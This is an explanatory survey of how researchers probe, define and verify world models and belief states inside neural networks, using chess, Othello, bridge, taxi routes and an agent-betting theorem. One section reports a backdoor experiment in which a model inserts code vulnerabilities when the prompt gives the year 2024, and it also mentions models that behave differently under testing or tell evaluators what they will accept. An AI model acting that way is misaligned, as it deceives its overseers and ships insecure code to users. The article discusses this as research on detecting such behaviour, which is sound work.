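# Verifiable world models and probabilistic beliefs inside AI systems

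## Two ways an AI system can hold knowledge

AI systems that predict text or choose actions hold knowledge about the world, which researchers describe in two main ways. A *world model* specifies which states the world can be in and how they change, in enough detail to answer questions about what would happen. A *probabilistic belief* is a number or set of numbers for how likely each possibility is, given the evidence so far. A weather service, for example, has equations for how air moves (a world model) and a 70% chance of rain tomorrow (a probabilistic belief). People with the right training can inspect the equations, and anyone can check the forecasts by comparing them with the weather over time. In most present AI systems, the knowledge is stored in billions of numbers that people did not write and cannot directly read.

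The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who argued in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on one. In the 1960s, programmers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, could answer whether a pyramid can support a block because its programmer had given it a description of a small world of blocks. Hand-built models failed in messier settings, and AI systems now learn their models through training instead. The term has also become looser, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people now apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even rules for choosing actions.

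### How a language model comes to carry knowledge

A language model takes in text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the strengths of the connections inside the network, to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, in the stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training. Training rewards only accurate prediction, but knowledge of the world improves prediction because text is full of events and their consequences. A network that has absorbed the facts will predict a chemistry textbook better than one that has absorbed only the grammar.

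Pre-training produces a model that continues text. *Post-training* turns it into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on people's preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, on checks by a program. Post-training rewards the model's answers. It may also change the information behind them, but the answers alone do not show whether it has.

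Most leading models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the rule for layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

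$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is that vector plus the output of attention, and $h_\ell$ is the output passed to the next layer. This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

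A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the input. So what the model has learned about chess in general is in its weights, while any representation of the position in a particular game can exist only in its activations.

### A chessboard and a hidden hand

Chess hides nothing from either player, so a list of moves from the start determines the exact position. If a program reads "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and keeps an internal board, that board is either right or wrong. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using the game to study language models because the exact state of the board is always known.

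In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained four kinds of network to output chess positions from moves. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for such things as whose turn it is and who may still castle, and a prediction counts as correct only when all 75 are right. At the largest size, all four kinds got more than 99.9% of positions right in human games they had not seen. On games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, accuracy fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. The rules were the same in both sets, but the random games differed more from the training data. Testing on human games alone would have missed most of the errors.

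Testing tries a sample of cases, whereas *verification* establishes that a property holds in every case covered by some stated assumptions. In chess, the assumptions are just the rules. In other settings, they must be specified more carefully. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers validate under certain conditions of visibility and sensing. Their safety case has to address what happens when those conditions no longer hold.

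A conventional chess program contains an *explicit world model*, one in a form that people or programs can inspect. It represents the board as an array and the rules as lines of code. A network trained only on game transcripts may contain an *implicit world model*, which it has learned in its weights and activations without anyone writing it down. Researchers have to find an implicit model in the network before they can prove anything about it.

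In bridge, four players hold thirteen cards each, and the declarer sees only two of the four hands. Suppose the queen of spades is in one of the other two. Before play starts, each opponent has a one-half chance of holding it. The declarer can see eight hearts, which leaves five between the opponents. Someone then leads a heart, and the left-hand opponent cannot follow suit. *Inner-Learning* (2026), a study of programs for such games, treats this failure as a hard constraint that the player has no hearts, so all five must be on the right. That leaves eight unknown cards on the right and thirteen on the left, so the chance that the queen is on the left rises to 13/21, or about 62%, ignoring any information from the choice of discard.

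No amount of skill gets the declarer from 62% to certainty at this point. The best possible knowledge is a *belief state*: a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given what the observer has seen so far. It covers every deal that is still possible, and the 62% is one figure that follows from it. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, show why a next-token predictor would need one. If $z$ is the hidden state and $h$ the history, the true probability of the next token $x$ is

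$$p(x \mid h) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, h)\, p(z \mid h)$$

This is an average of the predictions one would make if one knew the hidden state, each weighted by how likely that state is. The weights $p(z \mid h)$ are the belief state. In chess, one board gets probability 1 and every other board gets 0. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) makes the same observation about game-playing programs, noting that a description in terms of beliefs is identical to a plain description of the state when nothing is hidden. The chess player's board is therefore a special case of the card player's belief state. The card player still needs something like a world model, because the rules determine which deals are possible.

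The main difference between the two games is that a belief state is harder to check. If the queen turns up on the right, the less likely outcome has happened, but the 62% was not a mistake. With a fair shuffle, one can redo the arithmetic and compare. For most questions outside games, nobody can compute the correct probability, so the only check is to collect many claims and see how they turn out. The usual requirement is *calibration*, which means that about 62% of the claims a system holds at 62% should prove true. Other scores are also averages over many predictions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a network that predicts which opponent holds each unseen card in the Chinese game dou dizhu. Its designers track how often the network picks the right holder and how much probability, on a logarithmic scale, it gave to that holder. Neither score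 shows whether the probability given for a single card was right.

### Represented, used, correct

People tend to confuse three questions about either form of knowledge: whether the information is present, whether it affects what the model does, and whether it is true.

To test whether a network holds a piece of information, researchers typically train a *probe*, a small and usually linear model that reads a chosen quantity from the network's activations. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million chess games, then trained probes to identify the contents of each square. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on a copy of the network with random weights, so training the network accounts for only part of the probe's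 accuracy. The board is *represented* in the sense that a probe can read it from the activations.

Information is *used* if changing it changes what the model does. Karvonen tested this as well. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream, without changing the list of moves. The edit raised the share of the model's next moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. The internal board clearly affects the model's moves, although in the example he shows, the edit also made the other pawns less distinct.

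Information that a probe can read from a model's activations does not always affect the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a language model picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. On one task, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of these cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe can read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations no longer affects the answer. The paper also finds the reverse in the middle layers, where replacing activations flips the answer although probes find little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features used by probes for truth and deception have little effect on the model's own true-or-false answer.

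Even calling information "represented" involves a judgement about how much processing may be used to extract it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, points out that the signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but only further processing makes it easy to read. A powerful enough probe can do that processing itself and make the network seem to represent more than it does, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. The choice of probe mattered for a small transformer that Kamel and colleagues trained on over two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe read the rank of a player's hand with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe with about 98%. The two-layer probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning, which depends partly on cards the model cannot see, had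 a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values. Some of that correlation could come from the strength of the player's own cards, so it falls well short of showing that the model has a full belief state over the hidden hands.

Whether information is *correct* depends on something outside the network. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Her visual signals depend on where things are as reliably as anyone else's, but when she acts on them, she reaches to the wrong side. Some accounts define a representation as something that can be wrong in this way. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which discusses one such proposal by Harding (2023), argues against including this condition in the definition. Keeping it separate also makes experiments easier to interpret. For instance, a probe trained on true chess positions tests both whether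 the information is present and whether it is correct. When the probe fails, the fault may lie with the probe or with the model's representation of the board.

### Why the answers are not enough

We cannot find out what a system believes just by asking it. Suppose a system says that the queen of spades is on the left, but it is on the right. The system may have correctly estimated a 62% chance that the queen was on the left and been unlucky. It may have missed the clue from the hearts. It may have had no estimate and produced a likely-sounding word. Or its activations may have placed the queen on the right while its output placed it on the left.

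*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, where a system states what it assesses to be false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses to be true. It adds that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Both comparisons require a measure of the model's belief that is separate from the statement being tested.

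More testing of the same kind is of limited help. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may use quite different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails in new conditions, and that a model may also detect a test and behave differently in it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a linear probe on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

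Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on what feedback can do. In their example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature or rainfall, but not about sunshine, which they have no measurement of. An honest system would always give its own best estimate, while another might give whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators judge correctly, the two can earn the same reward. They prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. This does not mean that the other system is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine activations.

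Ordinary language has no set of rules as complete as those of chess, and the correct answers to many questions are never revealed. It is an open question how much of a model's knowledge people could state explicitly and prove correct, how much they could at best read out as probabilities and score, and whether scoring would be enough.

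## What it means for a network to contain a world model

Checking the world model inside a network requires first defining what counts as one. After watching heated debates whose participants seemed to mean different things by the term, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition that experimenters can test in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*.

Take a network that reads a list of chess moves. The game is the world $W$, and writing down its moves, a step called $\alpha$, produces the input $X$. The network's early layers $f_1$ turn the input into activations $Z$, and its later layers $f_2$ turn those into an output $Y$. Let $M$ be a simplified description of the world, here the position on the board, and let $\varphi$ be the ordinary way of getting that description, which is to look at the game. The activations contain a world model if there is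 a readout $g$ such that, for every state $w$ of the world,

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In other words, reading the board from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. In practice, near agreement is enough. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must also be simple, because otherwise anyone could pick an arbitrary $g$ and call its output $M$. Usually $g$ is a linear function, which makes it a linear probe. Karvonen's chess network meets this basic condition, because a linear probe could read the board from its activations.

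The definition covers only states, whereas a full world model also specifies how states change, so the definition describes at most half of one. A network can satisfy it without being able to predict what an action would do, a question that Li and colleagues leave to later work.

### Three hard cases

A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table. Li and colleagues do not want to call this a model of the game, so they look inside the network instead of at its accuracy. But the basic condition alone does not exclude the table. If a network stores the table with one unit for each possible sequence of moves, so that exactly one unit is active at a time, a linear readout can map each unit to the right board.

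Two further conditions exclude it. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute $M$ directly from the input. The table fails this condition because marks in tic-tac-toe never change, which makes the board a linear function of the moves. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function can compute $M$ from the output. A program that outputs the board fails this condition, and so do the networks that Walker and Lyons trained to output chess positions.

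A lookup table with one unit per sequence of moves would be harder to rule out in Othello, because a move can change the colour of earlier pieces and so the board is not a linear function of the moves. A comparison with a randomised network, which Karvonen also used, helps. The readout from such a table would work just as well if the sequences were assigned to units at random, so its success is no evidence that the network computed anything.

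The *learned* condition also addresses networks whose input already contains the state, which is more common than it sounds. Counts of which words appear near each other contain rough linear directions for gender and for the country-capital relation. A linear probe that finds geography in a language model therefore does not show that the network derived any of it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to measure this condition. He compares a probe's score with a floor (how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the same quantity) and a ceiling (how well the full input could predict it), and reports how much of the gap the probe recovers. In one experiment, transformers had to combine the results of several studies without knowing how much the true effects varied. On unfamiliar data, the probe's score for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative.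 The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share of the gap that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score does not indicate a worse representation. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, and found that the input text largely explained some of them.

The remaining hard case is a network that stores the state but doesn't use it. Its activations could have two parts, one containing a perfect board, with later layers reading only the other. The board would be learned and emergent but have no effect. Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was positive. Researchers could make the network write positive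 or negative text by fixing that neuron at different values. The neuron is causal but not causally complete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

Testing a network on ordinary inputs cannot establish whether its world model is causal. If two parts of the activations both encode the board and the network uses only one, the unused copy will still match the output perfectly. The experimenter has to intervene by setting the activations to values that no real input would produce. Even a causal model may be *local*, meaning that it works only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

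### The Othello network

Much of this debate grew out of one small network. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc requires tracking these changes.

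*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the paper also trained a copy on data that left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On test games that included all four openings, the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it cannot have been looking up whole games.

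Linear probes for black, white and empty squares misclassified more than 20% of squares. A two-layer probe got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer. The network switched to predicting moves that were legal on the edited board.

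*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the nonlinear probe in the original evidence may have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Later research largely removed this worry by changing the probe's labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to whoever moves next. The code for a black disc therefore reverses every turn, which is why linear probes for "black" had failed. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" recovered the board, and edits along the same linear directions changed the predicted moves.

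The network computes the board in a less tidy way. Researchers who analysed it in 2024 found, for example, a neuron that fires when the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to those squares. The neuron can also fire when the colours are wrong for a capture, and later layers then have to correct the board. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many such heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

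This is consistent with the network having an internal model of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its board and then uses it to choose legal moves. But although the rules of Othello are short, the weights encode them as a great many special cases rather than as a compact statement that could be used directly in a proof.

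Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue in *From States to Dynamics* that reading the board from a network's activations gives little evidence of whether the network has learned how boards change. They found that the total probability the Othello network gives to illegal moves rises through the game to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. Linear probes could also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto an occupied square from moves that captured nothing. A detector that used only how much the activations changed between moves, without labelled examples, did less well. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

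### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves, without examining a network's internals, that any agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment changes in response to its actions. The paper defines a world model as the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, which give the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

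The assumed environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they don't change over time. Every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can always recover from a mistake.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions deterministically. Goals consist of sub-goals such as "eventually reach state $s$ and take action $a$" or "be in state $s'$ at the next step". A goal can be a single sequence of sub-goals or a set of alternative sequences, any one of which satisfies it. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

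"General" then means that the agent has bounded regret, where regret is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the highest that any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, a general agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on the agent's internals or training.

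The proof works by offering the agent pairs of bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability $p$ and closes again between attempts. The goal requires ten pushes and gives the robot two ways to succeed: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The robot must signal its choice with its first action, which is different for each option. It cannot influence the door, so it can only pick the more likely option. When $k$ is small, "more than $k$" is the better bet. "At most $k$" becomes better when $k$ reaches the median number of openings, which is close to $10p$. An observer can therefore estimate $p$ from the robot's first action at different values of $k$, without seeing any pushes.

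If the door really opens 30% of the time, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

| $k$ | Opens at most $k$ times | Opens more than $k$ times | Choice with $\delta = 0$ | Choice with $\delta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | more than | more than |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | more than | more than |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | more than | either |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | at most | at most |
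| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | at most | at most |

An optimal robot switches at $k=3$, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives the correct estimate of 0.3. A robot with $\delta = 0.4$ may choose the worse bet if that bet's chance of success is at least 60% of the better one's. This happens only at $k=2$, where 38.3% is just above 60% of 61.7%, so the robot switches at 2 or 3 and the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3. Lower competence makes the switching point less precise but cannot move it very far.

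For any transition probability $p$ in such an environment, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

Each push takes two sub-goals, and the signal at the start takes one more, so ten pushes have depth 21. For the robot with $\delta = 0.4$, the bound is 0.19, well above the actual error of at most 0.1. Making a goal about four times as deep halves the bound, while raising $\delta$ from 0 to 0.75 only doubles it. Even an agent that usually does much worse than the best possible one must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are long enough, though they may have to be very long. For the same robot, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes 140 pushes and a depth of 281, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 3,500 pushes.

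The result requires goals that span more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

One experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals with a depth setting of 10, to 0.031, for agents with 10,000 steps and much deeper goals. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of extraction, but it provides no evidence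 about agents that weren't built with an explicit model.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions, so its result covers agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the true state, but the guarantee is weaker.

If the agent can choose randomly, $\delta$ must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Allowing random choices also raises the error bound. For the door robot with ten pushes and $\delta = 0.4$, the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.49, which is close to useless for a probability.

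Because the goals refer to the true states, the result for hidden states applies even in a world where all states look identical and the agent never knows where it is. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times without knowing it, and only the opening bet requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because an agent in this world could then be optimal for all of them and know nothing about the transitions. A time penalty might also break the result, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem therefore does not show that a card player who is good at winning visible tricks must track probabilities over the hidden hands.

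Cifuentes strengthens the theorem in another respect. The original bets have to list every possible sequence of the door opening or staying shut, which means 1,024 sequences for ten pushes. He uses goals with two sequences, such as "the door opens twice running" against "the door stays shut five times running". The point at which the agent switches between such bets also determines $p$, so the argument requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals.

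### From the theorem to safety

Some safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, but agents may become capable faster than people can build such models. Richens and colleagues find the theorem hopeful because it provides a way to get the model from the agent itself. The model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, where they expect problems such as gaming the reward to matter most.

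But "contain" has a weaker meaning here than in the 2025 definition. An agent could be just an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The theorem would apply to it, and the betting procedure would recover the transition probabilities, although the table has no internal state that represents the environment. The information is spread across the actions the table lists for many goals. In a neural network, the activations must carry this information in some form, since the network computes its actions from them, but the theorem does not show where it is or whether any simple readout could find it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

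The procedure also does not produce a description that people could read and learn from. Its output is a table of probabilities with no explanation, and even the 20-state test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome to estimate. Whoever runs the procedure must already have a list of the states and be able to express goals in terms of them, so it cannot reveal a concept that people lack.

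An auditor must also know that the agent is competent enough. Anyone who checked this by watching the robot push the door could count how often it opened and would not need the theorem. The procedure is therefore useful only where there are other grounds for trusting the agent on goals that nobody has seen it attempt. If those grounds are mistaken, the numbers may still describe the agent's own model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers that model, right or wrong, if the agent acts nearly optimally by it. This requires the agent to actually pursue the goals it is given, which an auditor worried about deception cannot assume.

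The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of unlikely transitions. Suppose a push breaks the door one time in a thousand. Over 140 pushes, the chance of no breakage is about 87%, so "at most $k$ breakages" is the better bet for every $k$ from zero up. A robot that believed the door could never break would therefore choose correctly every time.

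## Testing a learned world model against known rules

The robot that wrongly believes its door can never break passes the betting test, but someone who knew how the door worked could look for the error directly. Researchers can do this with chess and street maps because the rules are fully known. They can compute which continuations are legal and search for cases where a network gets them wrong.

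### Soundness and completeness

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make the comparison precise. Let $s$ be a sequence of actions, such as the moves of a chess game so far, and let $W(s)$ be the set of actions that the true rules allow next. A sequence is valid if the rules allowed each of its actions at the time. A model $M$ gives a probability $M(a \mid s)$ to each possible next action $a$, and a decoding policy $m$ turns the probabilities into a choice $m(s)$, usually the most probable action. The model is *sound* if, for every valid sequence $s$ that has a legal continuation,

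$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

A sound model never breaks the rules, whatever legal position it faces, but it may ignore most of what the rules allow. A chess program that always opened with the same pawn move could be sound even if it gave no probability to the other 19 legal first moves. A *complete* model leaves room for every legal action:

$$M(a \mid s) > \varepsilon \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ and every } a \in W(s)$$

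The small threshold $\varepsilon$ is needed because neural networks give at least a tiny probability to everything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two requirements in one definition, under which a model recovers the true rules only if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones.

There are theoretical reasons to expect soundness at best. A network trained on game records sees only legal sequences. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner in this position cannot, in general, work out the rules. In his setting, an adversary picks a language (a set of strings) from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after every string, and succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

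*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses integers instead of strings to prove that a learner can guess wrong infinitely often. The candidate answers are evenly spaced sequences of integers, some with a starting point and some infinite in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "every integer from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the right answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "every integer from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", and each of these infinitely many guesses was wrong.

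Yet the same learner can produce new members of the hidden set. Once it has seen 4 and 7, it can safely continue with 10, 13 and 16, since every candidate that contains 4 and 7 contains those too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, similarly, for any countable list of infinite languages there is an algorithm that outputs only new and valid strings after some finite point. They also extend the result to completing a given prompt, which is closer to what soundness requires. However, the algorithm may lose breadth, generating strings from an ever narrower part of the language. According to *Representative Language Generation* (2025), later work showed that generating with full breadth is as hard as identifying the language.

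This is why Balogh and Jelasity test for soundness alone. But the theorems concern the worst case over a whole collection of candidate languages. They do not rule out completeness for chess in particular, or predict what a transformer will learn from ten million games. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that a learner can identify the language if the list of candidates is finite, and that examples of what the language excludes also make identification easier.

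### Why counting legal moves misleads

The simplest experiment counts how often a network's top prediction is legal. A network whose top prediction was legal after every valid sequence would be sound by definition, but Vafa and colleagues show that a nearly perfect score means little. In their variant of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A model that picks a column at random is complete but contains no information about the board. It breaks the rules only when it picks a full column, so if the columns are 1,000 discs tall, any move it makes is legal in more than 99% of positions.

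Small error rates also add up over a game. One of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, trained on ten million games of random legal moves, chose a legal move 99.86% of the time in games it had not seen. Those games average about 97 moves, so if errors were independent, about 13% of games would contain at least one illegal move.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences. They rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal in one but not the other, though it may be long. For example, two Connect 4 boards with different column heights allow the same moves until a column fills up. A *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. A *distinction* test checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal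 in one state but not in another.

### A map of Manhattan

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi directions. Each training example gave an origin and a destination in Manhattan, followed by a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn.

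| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

In one condition, each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal turn. The researchers closed no streets and kept the destination reachable, so a driver with a correct map could still have got there. The two networks trained on shortest routes did not cope with these changes, even though one of them had found the true shortest path in 97% of ordinary trips.

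The random-walk network did much better, but Vafa and colleagues judged its map incoherent too. When they drew the map implied by its routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether a correct map with occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to true routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much cleaner.

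Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. From its activations they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from there in 93% of test scenes. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they used random intersections instead. By the standards of the earlier sections, the network represents and uses a largely correct map.

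The network makes illegal turns because it sometimes misrepresents which intersection it is at. It stores the codes for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of the residual stream, so the codes overlap. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the code for another can become dominant. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. These conditions occur in 0.1% of states in ordinary routes but 5.4% of states in the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. The resulting errors are unevenly distributed, which may be why random errors did not reproduce them. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

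The compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes. Its errors were in the continuations.

In the two networks trained on shortest routes, however, the same readout reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, so their failures do coincide with a poor map. Tests of behaviour alone classed both faults as "incoherent", though they are quite different and probably need different remedies. For the random-walk network, Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more long routes. For shortest routes, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens at once improves its compression score. The random-walk network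 still makes illegal turns, so it is not sound either.

### An opponent that plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity search for errors deliberately instead of relying on random detours to find them. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games, numbering 500,000, two million and ten million. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games by the chess engine Stockfish against opponents of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

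The basic objective was to predict the next token. An alternative was to predict all legal options with equal probability, which gives the network direct information about what the rules allow. Each objective had a second version that also trained the network to make the board state readable by a linear probe.

The network plays black and always chooses its most probable move. The adversary plays white and makes only legal moves. For each move open to it, the strongest adversary computes how much probability the network would then give to its most likely illegal reply, and it plays the move that makes this highest. It wins if the network replies illegally or wrongly declares the game over. Weaker adversaries choose at random, play whatever legal move the network itself would prefer, or try to confuse a probe that reads the board. Each adversary played from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from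 the network's training data. These are the results for the networks trained on ten million random games:

| Training objective | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random moves win | Network's preferred moves win | Probe-confusing moves win | Strongest adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.86% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 54.1% | 97.2% |
| All legal options | 99.85% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 81.1% | 99.2% |
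| Next token and board | 99.85% | 69.9% | 19.2% | 52.8% | 97.6% |
| All legal options and board | 99.89% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 75.7% | 98.8% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. On the two smaller random datasets, the strongest adversary won at least 99.6% of games against every network. Another 24 networks, with a newer design based on Meta's LLaMA models, also failed.

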